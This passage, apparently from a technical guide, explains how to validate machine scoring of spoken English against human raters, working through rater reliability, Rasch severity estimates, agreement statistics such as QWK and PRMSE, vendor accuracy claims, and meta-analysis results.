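The formula is limited, however, because Cronbach's alpha ignores differences in rater severity. A rater who takes two points off every score does not lower alpha. In a crossed design, this does not change the ranking because it affects all speakers equally. In a nested design, only some speakers get the severe rater, so severity adds to the error and reaching 0.80 would take more than seven raters.

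Ishikawa also limited how harsh or lenient raters could be. Raters entered scores in a spreadsheet that displayed their average and standard deviation (a measure of spread), and had to keep the average between 4 and 6 out of 10 and the standard deviation between 2 and 3. The rule is reasonable when everyone scores the same 140 speeches. In an examination where each rater gets different candidates, a rater with an unusually strong group would have to mark good speakers down to comply.

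Raters' errors also have to be independent. If raters confer, or learned the same bad habit in training, their errors don't cancel out and the formula overstates the reliability of the average. The model treats a bias that all qualified raters share as part of the true score, not as error. If every rater undervalues a certain accent, adding more raters only gives a more precise estimate of the undervalued score.

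Raters also differ in how well they agree with others. The best ICNALE rater had a correlation of 0.88 with the consensus of the other raters. The average correlation (0.62) was well below the median (0.73), which suggests that a minority agreed very poorly with everyone else. Better training or selection of raters might therefore raise reliability more cheaply than a larger panel.

### Sampling the whole score range

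Reliability depends on the speakers as well as the raters. Suppose true scores in the full population have a variance of 1, and one rater's errors have a variance of 0.25. The rater's reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. At a selective university, students' true scores might have half the standard deviation, and so a variance of only 0.25. If the rater's error variance stays the same, reliability falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50.

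Correlations between machine and human scores fall for the same reason. If the machine's errors are as large as the rater's and independent of them, its correlation with the rater also drops from 0.80 to 0.50. A reader who saw only the second study might wrongly conclude that the machine works badly.

A sample with too many extreme speakers has the opposite effect. If the researcher picks beginners and near-native speakers, so that the standard deviation of true scores is 1.5 instead of 1, the correlation rises to 0.90. These groups are easy to separate, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of how well the machine separates candidates near a pass mark.

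The usual solution is to sample at random from the people who will take the test and add extra recordings at rare score levels. In its hypothetical study of drift, ETS requires at least 25 answers at every score point in a sample of 2,000. Extra recordings at the ends of the scale let researchers check whether the machine gives too few extreme scores, but researchers must then weight overall statistics to match the real proportions of each score.

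Researchers need an earlier score to find these rare recordings, but they should leave that score out of the comparison. Some of the answers that one rater gave the top score were scored too high by mistake. New raters will tend to score those answers lower, and so will an accurate machine, which would then seem too harsh compared with the original scores.

### Why examiners in a large test may agree better

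Human ratings of speech can be much more reliable than the ICNALE figure of 0.371. For the 2026 version of TOEFL, Manna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between two human raters on 1,521 randomly sampled speaking responses. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, two raters together would have a reliability of 0.98, about the same as the 80 ICNALE raters.

Training probably explains part of the gap. TOEFL raters must pass a certification test, then a calibration test at the start of every session for the task they will score. Scoring leaders monitor all raters, including experienced ones, throughout the day. The speakers also differ. The ICNALE learners were between levels A2 and B2, while the TOEFL scale runs from A1 to C2, and a wider range of ability raises correlations even if the raters are no better.

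The TOEFL tasks are also easier to score consistently. The 0.96 covers the whole speaking section, and in one of its two tasks candidates repeat sentences, so a rater can check the answer against a known text. ICNALE speakers had to persuade a supervisor to let them keep a part-time job, which leaves more room for raters to disagree.

Manna and colleagues also give a reliability of 0.94 for the whole speaking section, with a standard error of measurement of 0.22 on the six-point scale. The reliability figure is also Cronbach's alpha, but here it measures consistency across questions rather than raters, that is, whether candidates who do well on one question also do well on the others. A test can have consistent raters and still have too few questions to measure a candidate precisely.

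IELTS's *Test statistics* reports a reliability of 0.90 between speaking raters for 2024–2025, based on the original and new marks of re-marked tests. IELTS automatically re-marks a test when the speaking or writing score is markedly different from the listening and reading scores. These tests may contain more examiner errors than most, which would make the figure too low. They may also include more extreme scores, which would make it too high. Neither this figure nor the one for TOEFL can be applied to another study, so every validation should estimate the reliability of its own raters.

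### Estimating severity with many-facet Rasch measurement

Many-facet Rasch measurement jointly estimates each speaker's ability, each task's difficulty and each rater's severity. A facet is anything that systematically affects scores. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), explains that a candidate's result can depend on the "luck of the draw" in which rater they get. The method can correct for this.

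*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the model in its usual form:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

Pₖ is the probability that the speaker gets score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. The threshold measures how hard it is to move up to score k from the score below. All four quantities on the right are on the same scale, in units called logits.

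If a speaker has an ability of 1.0, a task has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between scores 3 and 4 is 0, then with a severe rater (0.5) the sum is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0, or 0.3. Given that the score is either 3 or 4, the chance of a 4 is 57%. With a lenient rater (−0.5), the sum for the same speaker and task is 1.3, and the chance of a 4 rises to 79%.

A computer program estimates the abilities, difficulties and severities that best explain all the scores. This requires overlap in what the raters score. If raters A and B score the same 30 recordings, and B and C both score another 30, the program can compare A with C through B. If the morning examiners share no recordings, candidates or tasks with the afternoon examiners, the program can't determine whether the afternoon examiners were more severe or had weaker candidates. A well-linked nested design can recover much of the information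 that a crossed design provides, at a much lower cost.

Researchers can include the AI in the analysis as another rater. This puts its severity on the same scale as each human rater's, so they can check whether it falls within the normal human range. They can also test whether its severity changes with the task. *AI-Based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment* (2025) used this design with 50 learners of English, five trained raters and ChatGPT-5.

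Results from a related model in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) show why severity is worth estimating for each machine separately. On both of the test's tasks, an LLM was the most lenient scorer and a conventional machine-learning model was the strictest, with the human raters in between. On the second task, the humans' scoring also varied more from one scenario to another than either machine's did. The humans may have been inconsistent, or they may have been using sensible judgement about context that the machines lacked.

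A severity estimate does not show how a machine spreads its scores. A machine could give weak speakers a point too many and strong speakers a point too few and still have a severity near zero. ClarityEnglish's *2024 DST calibration event report* describes a speaking test scored by an AI and six people. The AI's average of 3.04 was close to the first human rater's 3.20, but its scores were more widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.21 against 0.96. This difference may not hold up elsewhere, since there were only 34 test takers, and the company warns about the small sample.

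Fit statistics can reveal such patterns by comparing the scores a rater gave with those the model predicts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that in Rasch measurement, poor fit is a reason to investigate the raters, the tasks or the construct, not to adjust the model until it fits. If the machine's scores fit poorly, that is therefore a reason to listen to the recordings whose machine scores were most unexpected under the model.

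Including the machine as a rater can also contaminate the reference, because its scores help determine the ability estimates against which it is then judged. The effect is small with 80 human raters but large with two, and three LLMs that make similar errors could outweigh two human examiners. To avoid this, researchers can estimate the speakers' abilities from the human scores alone, fix those values, and then estimate the machine's severity and fit.

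## Measuring agreement between machine and human scores

Once researchers have independent human scores, they can compare each one with the machine's score for the same answer. Studies commonly use eight statistics to summarise how well the scores match. Each measures a different aspect of agreement, so a machine can do very well on one and badly on another with the same data.

### One hundred answers and eight statistics

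Suppose examiners score 100 spoken answers from 1 to 4, with one examiner per answer, and a machine scores the same answers.

| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Machine gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner gives 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Examiner gives 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Examiner gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Examiner gives 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
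| Total | 2 | 48 | 48 | 2 | 100 |

The machine and the examiners gave the same score to 64 of the 100 answers and differed by one point on the other 36. The machine scored 18 answers higher than the examiners did and 18 lower, so both sets of scores average 2.5. But the examiners gave 20 answers a 1 or a 4, and the machine gave 16 of those a 2 or a 3.

A useful baseline is a program that gives everyone a 2 regardless of the recording. In the formulas below, H is the examiner's score, M is the machine's, and SD is the standard deviation.

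| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers | Machine | Everyone gets 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Answers where M = H ÷ all answers | How often are the scores identical? | 64% | 40% |
| Within-one-point agreement | Answers where M and H differ by 0 or 1 ÷ all answers | How often does the machine avoid a large miss? | 100% | 90% |
| Mean absolute error | Average difference between M and H, ignoring the sign | How many points apart are the scores on average? | 0.36 | 0.70 |
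| SMD | (average M − average H) ÷ SD of H | Is the machine harsher or more lenient overall? | 0 | −0.62 |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of M and H ÷ (SD of M × SD of H) | Do higher human scores go with higher machine scores? | 0.67 | Undefined |
| QWK | 1 − (average squared difference ÷ the average expected by chance) | How much closer are the scores than chance would make them? | 0.63 | 0 |
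| ICC (absolute agreement) | Variance between answers ÷ (that variance + variance from severity + leftover variance) | How far can one score stand in for the other? | 0.63 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | Average of M − H, plus or minus 1.96 × SD of the differences | How far apart could the two scores of one answer plausibly be? | −1.18 to 1.18 | −2.08 to 1.08 |

Most of these formulas use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. An examiner's score of 1 or 4 is 1.5 points from the mean of 2.5, and a 2 or 3 is 0.5 points from it, so the examiners' variance is (20 × 1.5² + 80 × 0.5²) ÷ 100, or 0.65. The machine gave only four extreme scores, so its variance is lower, at 0.33. The standard deviations are the square roots, 0.81 and 0.57. The covariance multiplies the two scores' distances from their means for each answer and averages the products, which gives 0.31. The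 correlation is therefore 0.31 ÷ (0.81 × 0.57), or 0.67.

Correlation does not measure differences in severity. If a machine scored every response exactly one point below the examiner, on a scale extended down to 0, the correlation would be 1 even though the two scores never matched. The SMD would be −1.24. An SMD of 0 means only that the errors cancel out on average.

QWK is sensitive to both problems. It squares each difference, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. In the table, 36 answers are one point off, and the average squared difference is 0.36. If the machine's scores were shuffled at random among the answers, the expected average squared difference would be the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference between the means: 0.65 + 0.33 + 0, or 0.98. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.98, or 0.63. Giving everyone a 2 produces an average squared difference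 of 0.90. Shuffling identical scores leaves that figure unchanged, so QWK is 0. Cohen's kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is 0.41 for the machine.

The ICC is nearly equal to QWK here, and Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that the two are closely equivalent. But there are several types of ICC, and readers can't interpret the number unless a study names the type. A consistency ICC ignores severity, so the machine that takes a point off everyone would get 1, while its absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.57. Some software also reports the reliability of the average of the two scores, which is 0.78 for the table instead of 0.63.

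Limits of agreement are most useful for scores with many possible values, such as section totals. Researchers usually plot the difference between the machine and human scores against their average. For the 100 answers, the plot slopes downwards because the machine scores weak answers higher than humans do and strong answers lower. The limits alone do not show this slope.

This bunching in the middle is common in practice. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA (2026), describes its essay-marking model as slightly more conservative than human markers, with a narrower spread of scores. In an example from the ETS guide, an upgraded engine's scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 0.96 for the human raters' scores, even though the two sets of scores correlate at 0.78.

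QWK can be low even when exact agreement is high. Suppose examiners give 96 answers a 3 and four answers a 2, and the machine also gives four 2s, but to different answers. Exact agreement is 92%, but QWK is −0.04. Researchers sometimes call this the kappa paradox. The low QWK is still informative, because the machine found none of the weak answers. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena examine such problems in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, report that paper's advice to look at the full agreement table as well as a summary figure.

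A simulation in Yandi's (2026) *Operating Characteristics of Agreement Metrics in AI-Based Scoring* supports using several agreement statistics. Yandi gave simulated machine scores specific faults, such as a constant bias, too much spread, or compression towards the midpoint. Depending on the fault, some statistics still met the usual standards more often than others.

### Reading a claim of 98.3% within one point

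CoGrader, which sells an AI essay marker to teachers, announced in November 2026 that its scores were within one point of the official ones on 98.3% of 1,764 written answers to STAAR, the Texas school tests. The statistic works the same way for speech. The announcement in EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), reports 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for extended ones, so about three-fifths of the answers must have been short.

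The rubric on CoGrader's *AI STAAR SCR Grader* page scores short answers from 0 to 2. On that scale, a program that gave every answer a 1 would be within one point of the human score 100% of the time, compared with CoGrader's 99.7%. According to CoGrader's *STAAR TEKS Grading* page, some short answers are worth at most one point, so the two scores can't differ by more than that. The 99.7% is therefore almost no evidence that the machine can judge short answers.

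The figure for extended answers is more informative, but how much more depends on whether CoGrader compared total scores or scores on each part. CoGrader's *AI STAAR ECR Grader* page gives 0 to 3 points for organisation and ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling. Agreement within one point is a meaningful test on the total score, but it is much easier to reach on each part.

Exact agreement was 80.4%, which CoGrader compares with 63% to 75% between two trained Texas raters. This is better evidence, but the comparison may favour the machine. The answers came from released scoring guides and rater-training materials, which experts usually score by consensus, so the official scores probably contain less error than one rater's score in live marking. The grader also uses released scoring guides for calibration, so a school district should ask whether it had been given any of the test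 answers with their scores beforehand.

CoGrader's founder says the state's standard for two human raters is agreement within one point. When the Texas Education Agency studied its own machine scoring in 2024, it measured exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and standardized mean difference (SMD).

Another vendor's results show that a high rate of agreement within one point doesn't guarantee a high kappa. Teaching Lab Studio reports that EnlightenAI, an AI marker, was within one point of human scores on 98.17% of 437 papers, but its Cohen's kappa on the same papers was 0.33 and its QWK was 0.67.

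### What the 2012 thresholds rest on

The best-known standards for machine scores come from the 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, set out the limits that testing organisations took from it:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human scores of at least 0.70
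- A fall of less than 0.10 from the QWK between two humans, which the field calls degradation
- An SMD of less than 0.15 in either direction

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the machine accounts for about half of the variance in human scores. Half is a convention, and reaching it does not make decisions about candidates safe. The other two limits are also rules of thumb, although ACT (2023), in a report on its essay-scoring engine, treats the 0.10 limit as an "industry standard". Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Meeting the thresholds is weaker support for using a machine alone, because there is no human score to reveal its mistakes.

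The limits can conflict. One of the example programmes in the guide from ETS has five questions with written answers.

| Question | Human–human QWK | Machine–human QWK | Fall | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.148 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | None | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | None | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | None | −0.109 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | None | 0.013 |

Only question 5 meets all three limits. Question 1 has an acceptable SMD, but machine-human agreement is far lower than human-human agreement. On questions 2, 3 and 4, machine-human agreement is below 0.70 but higher than human-human agreement. ETS has no major concerns about questions 2 and 3 and considers question 4 less than desirable, so it does not apply the 0.70 limit automatically.

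Under a fixed threshold, a machine can fail because of the raters' errors as well as its own. As the next derivation shows, the highest expected correlation between a perfect machine's scores and one rater's scores is the square root of that rater's reliability. A single ICNALE rater had a reliability of 0.371 for fluency, so the limit there is 0.61, and a machine that gave every true score would fail the 0.70 test. With TOEFL's raters, whose scores had a correlation of 0.96, the limit would be about 0.98, and a machine at 0.70 would be a poor substitute.

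Exact agreement is easier to reach on a scale with fewer points, so a single threshold doesn't suit every scale. Tian and colleagues give typical targets of 85% for two-point scales and 60% for six-point scales.

### How high agreement can go

Uto derives two ceilings from the true-score model. Suppose a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.60 and a variance of 1. The true scores then have a variance of 0.60 and the errors 0.40. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance to 0.20, so the average has a variance of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

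The theoretical ceiling is the agreement of a machine that predicts true scores perfectly. The only variation it shares with the human average is the true score, so the covariance is 0.60. The machine's variance is 0.60 and the average's is 0.80:

correlation = 0.60 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.80) = √0.75 = 0.87

The human-like ceiling is the agreement of a machine whose errors are independent of the raters' but just as large. Its scores have a variance of 1, like those of any single rater:

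correlation = 0.60 ÷ √(1 × 0.80) = √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67

Uto uses a close approximation to convert these into QWK. QWK equals the correlation multiplied by a factor that is 1 when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and smaller otherwise. The factor is 0.95 for the 100 answers, so a correlation of 0.67 becomes a QWK of 0.63. If developers match the mean and spread of the machine's scores to those of the human scores, the ceilings for QWK are also about 0.87 and 0.67.

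Uto checked the method on simulated scores from 0 to 10, where the true scores are known. When the raters' errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, a perfect machine reached a QWK of 0.89 with the average of two raters, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.90. The two raters' QWK with each other was only 0.68.

A machine can agree with a consensus score better than one human rater agrees with another without being a better judge. If individual raters have a reliability of 0.60, the scores of any two correlate at 0.60, because both sets of scores contain error. A third rater's scores correlate at 0.67 with the average of the first two, because averaging removes some of their error. A machine as skilled as the third rater would also reach 0.67, so reporting "machine 0.67, human 0.60" would make it look better than a human rater of equal skill.

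The opposite mistake is to compare a rater with an average that includes the rater's own score. In this example, that correlation would be 0.89, and even a perfect machine would appear to fall short of it. The fair benchmark for a machine is how well an additional human rater, whose scores are not included in the reference score, agrees with it.

The choice of benchmark matters in practice. Uto computed the ceilings for ELLIPSE, a public set of English learners' essays that two raters scored on six traits. The human–human QWK averaged 0.50, the human-like ceiling was 0.58 and the theoretical ceiling was 0.82. The best published system that Uto lists had a QWK of about 0.69, although its developers split the data differently. This QWK is just below the 2012 threshold, above the human-like ceiling and well below the theoretical ceiling.

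A machine's agreement can also be expressed as a number of raters. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define rater equivalence as the smallest panel whose combined judgement does as well as the machine. In the example above, a machine with a correlation of 0.75 with the two-rater average is equivalent to a panel of two other raters, since √(0.75 × 0.75) is 0.75.

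Exceeding the human-like ceiling shows only that a machine predicts the average rating with less random error than one person does. If most of a panel misses that an answer is a recited speech, an examiner who notices will disagree with the consensus, and the calculation counts that disagreement as the examiner's error. If the machine also fails to detect the recitation, its score will match the consensus.

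### PRMSE: comparing the machine with true scores

The ceilings help readers interpret agreement with imperfect ratings. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, instead estimates how well the machine predicts the true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine and true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A machine that predicts true scores perfectly has a PRMSE of 1. Giving everyone the average true score yields a PRMSE of 0, and a machine that predicts less accurately than that has a negative PRMSE.

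Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate both quantities if two raters have scored some of the answers. If those ratings show that a single examiner's reliability in the table of 100 answers is 0.60, the examiners' variance of 0.65 consists of 0.39 for true scores and 0.26 for error. The average squared difference between machine and examiner is 0.36. If the machine's errors are independent of the examiners', this is the sum of the machine's error and the examiners' error, so the machine's share is 0.36 − 0.26, or 0.10. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.39, or 0.74. Giving every answer a 2 would produce a PRMSE of −0.64.

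Some of the examiners' 1s and 4s were themselves errors, which may explain part of the disagreement over the 16 misplaced answers. With a reliability of 0.60, the best straight-line estimate of the true score behind an examiner's 1 is 2.5 − 0.60 × 1.5, or 1.6. The machine's average for the ten answers that examiners scored 1 is 1.8. If true scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.39, about 11 of the 100 would round to a 1 or a 4. By that estimate, the examiners gave too many extreme scores (20) and the machine gave too few (four).

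The same table would imply a much less accurate machine if the examiners were more reliable. With a reliability of 0.90, their error variance would be only 0.065, so machine error would account for more of the disagreement and PRMSE would fall to 0.50. Without an estimate of rater reliability, readers cannot tell from the table how accurate the machine is.

Developers often stretch machine scores so that their mean and spread match the human ones. If the machine could give fractional scores, stretching them would raise QWK for the 100 answers from 0.63 to 0.67 but lower PRMSE from 0.74 to 0.56. The spread they are stretched to match comes partly from examiners' errors. Casabianca and colleagues found that stretching had almost no effect for the item they studied, where the machine predicted true scores nearly perfectly, but they expected a larger effect when the correlation is lower.

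PRMSE is also useful for comparing studies with different raters. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 answers, 200 raters and 25 machines. When they evaluated one good machine against pairs of raters, its correlation with the pair's average score was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly with each other and 0.86 when they agreed well, although the machine's scores had not changed. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Measuring the drop from human–human to human–machine agreement did not solve the problem, because when different machines were evaluated against different raters, that measure ranked some nearly perfect machines below mediocre ones.

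The main practical drawback of PRMSE is that it requires many double-marked answers. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if two raters' scores have a correlation above 0.65. These minimums apply whatever percentage of all answers is double-marked, and the double-marked answers must be a random sample. With 100 answers and raters who agreed poorly, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Studies with 11 students or 40 transcripts, like those of clinical interviews, are far too small for PRMSE.

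*Assessing Scoring Accuracy and Assessment Accuracy for Spoken Responses* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) covers PRMSE for speech, but the evidence on how high it needs to be comes from writing. Casabianca and colleagues took one item from an English test for schoolchildren, on which the machine had a PRMSE of 0.986, degraded the machine's scores in various ways, and recalculated which of four proficiency levels each of 11,532 pupils would get. Adding enough random noise to cut PRMSE to 0.46 reduced the share of pupils who got the same level as with human scoring from 99.3% to 96.8%. On a shortened test, where the item was worth 9% of the points instead of 5%, the share fell from 98.8% to 90.0%. In a speaking test with four equally weighted tasks, each task is worth 25%, so errors of this size would probably change more results.

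One suggested minimum for agreement between machine and human scores is 0.70, unless other evidence supports the machine scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, the decision to use machine scores should also depend on how much of the total score the machine determines and on the consequences for candidates.

Their experiment also shows why QWK should be reported with the SMD. When they shifted all the machine's scores by 0.57 of a true-score standard deviation, QWK was still 0.78. On the shortened test, 7.8% of pupils changed level.

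Casabianca and colleagues mention another item with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. If these figures described the same answers and rater errors were random, a QWK that high would require a PRMSE of at least about 0.4. A conflict this large is a reason to check whether the statistics were calculated from the same sample, with scores rounded the same way.

### When machine and human errors are related

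The PRMSE calculation assumed that the machine's errors are unrelated to the examiners'. If both tend to overrate the same answers, the comparison misses some of the machine's error. Suppose the two sets of errors in the table have a covariance of 0.05, which here means a correlation of only 0.22. The machine's average squared error is then 0.10 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.20, and the correct PRMSE is 0.49, but the usual calculation would still give 0.74.

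Human and machine errors can become related if raters see the machine's scores, if the machine learned from the same few raters who supply the reference scores, or if something like the length of an answer influences both. Resnick and colleagues use a yes-or-no example to show how uncertain the machine's accuracy can be. Suppose human labels are right 90% of the time and a machine matches them 90% of the time. The machine could be right every time, if all the disagreements are human errors, or only 80% of the time, if it repeats every human error and makes as many again of its own. Resnick and colleagues doubt that it is generally safe to assume the errors are unrelated.

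A machine also gets a higher PRMSE by copying a bias that all raters share, because the true-score model counts that bias as part of the true score. Suppose every examiner takes half a point off the 50 speakers who have a certain accent, although the rubric does not mention accent. Machine A has learned to do the same and predicts the examiners' true scores exactly, so its PRMSE is 1. Machine B follows the rubric perfectly and takes nothing off for accent. Its scores are half a point above the examiners' true scores for half the speakers, so its average squared error is 0.125. With the variances from the table, its PRMSE is 1 − 0.125 ÷ 0.39, or 0.68, and its SMD is 0.31.

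The fair machine fails both the suggested minimum for PRMSE and the 2012 limit for SMD, while the biased one meets both easily. To tell which machine is fair, researchers need evidence other than the panel's ratings, such as how well listeners in real conversations understand the speakers.

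## How closely machines match human raters of spoken English

Across 67 studies of learners' spoken English, the average correlation between machine and human scores is 0.654. This figure comes from *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (Wang and Min, 2026), a meta-analysis that pooled 392 correlations from studies dated 2007 to 2024. Results from the same study tend to be similar because they share speakers, raters and software. The meta-analysis therefore used a three-level model, which separates sampling error, variation within studies and variation between studies, so that a study with 20 results doesn't count as 20 independent studies.

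| What the machine scored | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery (fluency and pronunciation together) | 0.784 | 0.679 to 0.857 |
| Overall speaking proficiency | 0.686 | 0.640 to 0.728 |
| Fluency | 0.618 | 0.435 to 0.752 |
| Pronunciation | 0.606 | 0.502 to 0.693 |
| Content | 0.574 | 0.417 to 0.697 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 0.499 | 0.321 to 0.643 |

Software can measure pauses and speech rate directly, which helps it score delivery. Grammar scores usually depend on a transcript, and many systems apply measures of complexity designed for writing. These measures suit speech poorly because people repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished. The intervals for the last four rows overlap so much that their order could easily change with more studies.

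Agreement between machines and human raters has improved slowly. The pooled correlation was 0.597 for 2007–2010, 0.641 for 2011–2017 and 0.680 for 2018–2024, when transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, became common. Newer systems score harder tasks and more criteria, so these averages may understate the technical progress.

Wang and Min note that the average, 0.654, is below the usual minimum of 0.70, and conclude that high-stakes tests still need human raters. But the average is a poor guide to any particular test. Some of the studies correlated human scores with a single feature, such as speech rate, that nobody would use alone to score a test. Those results averaged only 0.433, which lowers the overall average. The data also show signs of publication bias, in which weak results stay unpublished, and this would raise the average. Conference papers averaged 0.689 and dissertations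 0.353.

### Why the correlation varies between studies

How closely machine scores match human scores depends partly on how much speech goes into each score. Correlations between the two averaged 0.555 for single answers and 0.718 for a speaker's total score. Adding up several answers cancels some of the random error in both the human and the machine scores. A vendor's correlation for a whole test therefore can't justify using the machine's scores to give feedback on one answer.

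The correlation between machine and human scores also depends heavily on how reliable the human scores are, because rater error lowers it even when the machine's scores stay the same. In the meta-analysis, correlations were higher in studies whose raters agreed more closely. They averaged 0.663 with trained raters and 0.523 with untrained ones.

Speech recognition is easier in constrained tasks, such as reading a sentence aloud, because the likely words are roughly known in advance. For overall proficiency, agreement with human raters averaged 0.745 on constrained tasks and 0.668 on unconstrained ones. Across all criteria, however, the two averages were almost the same (0.650 and 0.632), while tests that mixed several kinds of task reached 0.814. For content, agreement was higher when candidates had something to read or hear first (0.627 against 0.441), probably because the machine can compare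 the answer with the source material.

Wang and Min tested these influences one at a time, so the apparent effect of one may be due to another. For example, machines agreed more closely with human raters on children's speech than on adults' (0.776 against 0.629), although speech recognition usually makes more mistakes with children. Wang and Min suspect this is because the studies of children used newer algorithms.

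Speech recognition accuracy had no significant effect on how closely machine scores matched human ratings. Studies with fewer recognition errors tended to report higher correlations, but the trend was small enough to be due to chance. Pauses can still be measured when a few words are wrong, and recognition errors may even reflect proficiency, because speech that software misrecognises is often hard for people to understand. The cleanest transcript is also not always the best for scoring, because some recognisers correct learners' grammar and so remove mistakes that should lower the score.

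In *CASA*, Phan, Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2026) tested a grader that combines Whisper, a speech recognition model, with a small LLM. They used Speak & Improve, a public collection of English learners' answers scored from 2.0 (A2) to 5.5 (a high C1). When they replaced the standard recogniser with one that keeps hesitations and slips, the typical error (root mean squared error, or RMSE) fell from 0.553 to 0.485 for A2 speakers but rose from 0.554 to 0.617 for C1 speakers. The replacement was also a larger model, so the change in transcripts may not be the only cause. The overall error hardly changed, because the improvement for A2 speakers and the decline for C1 speakers nearly cancelled out.

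The meta-analysis leaves out conversations between people and spoken dialogues with a machine, so it provides little evidence about interviews or group discussions. It covers only studies of spoken English that were written in English. It also excludes studies that report only kappa, QWK, percentage agreement or average error, because these can't be converted to correlations. As a result, its averages don't show whether machines were too lenient or too harsh.

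### From early engines to tests in use

The first scoring engines for spontaneous speech had modest results. *Evaluating automated evaluation systems for spoken English proficiency* (Chen and Sun, 2025) cites correlations of 0.57 to 0.68 between SpeechRater scores and human ratings of spontaneous TOEFL answers, and 0.77 to 0.92 for Pearson's automated Versant tests across several languages. The ranges come from different tasks, speakers and raters, so they don't show that Versant had the better software.

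Recent figures on recordings from a test in use are much higher. Ma and colleagues built three research graders for Linguaskill and tested them on 1,049 complete tests of general English. The correlation with examiners' overall scores was 0.934 for the grader that used sound, 0.942 for the one that used transcripts, and 0.954 for Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM trained further on scored answers. On 712 tests of business English, the figures were 0.922, 0.928 and 0.938. The speech LLM was best both times, but the older designs were close. Readers would also need the correlation between two examiners on the same tests to judge whether 0.954 is as good as a human examiner.

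Some of this agreement comes from combining the parts of the test. On the last part alone, which has five short answers, the fine-tuned model's correlation was 0.892.

The figures also depend heavily on which recordings are scored. One version of the model, which Ma and colleagues trained only on Linguaskill, correlated at 0.951 with examiners on four parts of the general English test. On the same four parts of Speak & Improve, the correlation was 0.824. A narrower range of ability, less consistent human scores or poorer recordings could all cause such a drop. A testing organisation that buys a grader because of its results elsewhere should expect a similar drop until it has tested the grader on its own candidates.

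In another experiment, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio only on sentences read aloud, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.911 with overall scores on the whole test. They take this as a sign that it can assess grammar and word choice, which is possible because the underlying LLM has learned a great deal about language. But people who read aloud well also tend to speak grammatically, so a grader that mainly measured pronunciation and fluency could get a similar result.

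### A fluency scorer that beats most single raters

Uehara tested a much simpler system on 130 speeches from the ICNALE archive, with the rater panel's average as the reference. The speeches are 90-second extracts from role-plays. The system averages five measurements without learning from human scores. Four of them describe timing:

- the share of time spent silent
- the average number of words between pauses
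- words per second, including pauses
- the rate of long pauses

The fifth is the recogniser's confidence in the words it heard, a rough stand-in for how intelligible the speaker is.

This average had a rank correlation of 0.764 with the panel's fluency scores. Individual raters had a mean correlation of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. Adding a fluency judgement from an LLM, DeepSeek-chat, raised the system's correlation to 0.818, better than 81% of the raters.

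The LLM read only a transcript with pause information, and it contributed less than the increase might suggest. It gave only about six different scores, which left 27% of all pairs of speakers tied, and the timing features put the tied speakers in order. Uehara also tried three ways of describing pauses to the LLM. The correlation was 0.774 with overall pause statistics, 0.705 with each pause marked in the transcript, and 0.687 with an added instruction to penalise pauses in the middle of clauses. With 130 speeches, differences of this size could be chance. Still, they suggest that software, not the LLM, should calculate the timing, because marking where each pause fell did not improve the LLM's scores.

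Beating a single ICNALE rater is a fairly weak test because the raters disagreed so much with one another. Uehara works for a company, Aflo Technologies, and the study covers one task and speakers from ten Asian countries and regions, so independent tests on other speakers would be valuable. The main results also relied on official transcripts to separate the learner's speech from the interviewer's. When software did this instead on 125 speeches, the correlations fell to about 0.72 for the measurements alone and 0.78 with the LLM. A practice app would probably perform closer to these figures. It would also need a reference group of speakers, because the system standardises each speaker's measurements against those of the others in the sample.

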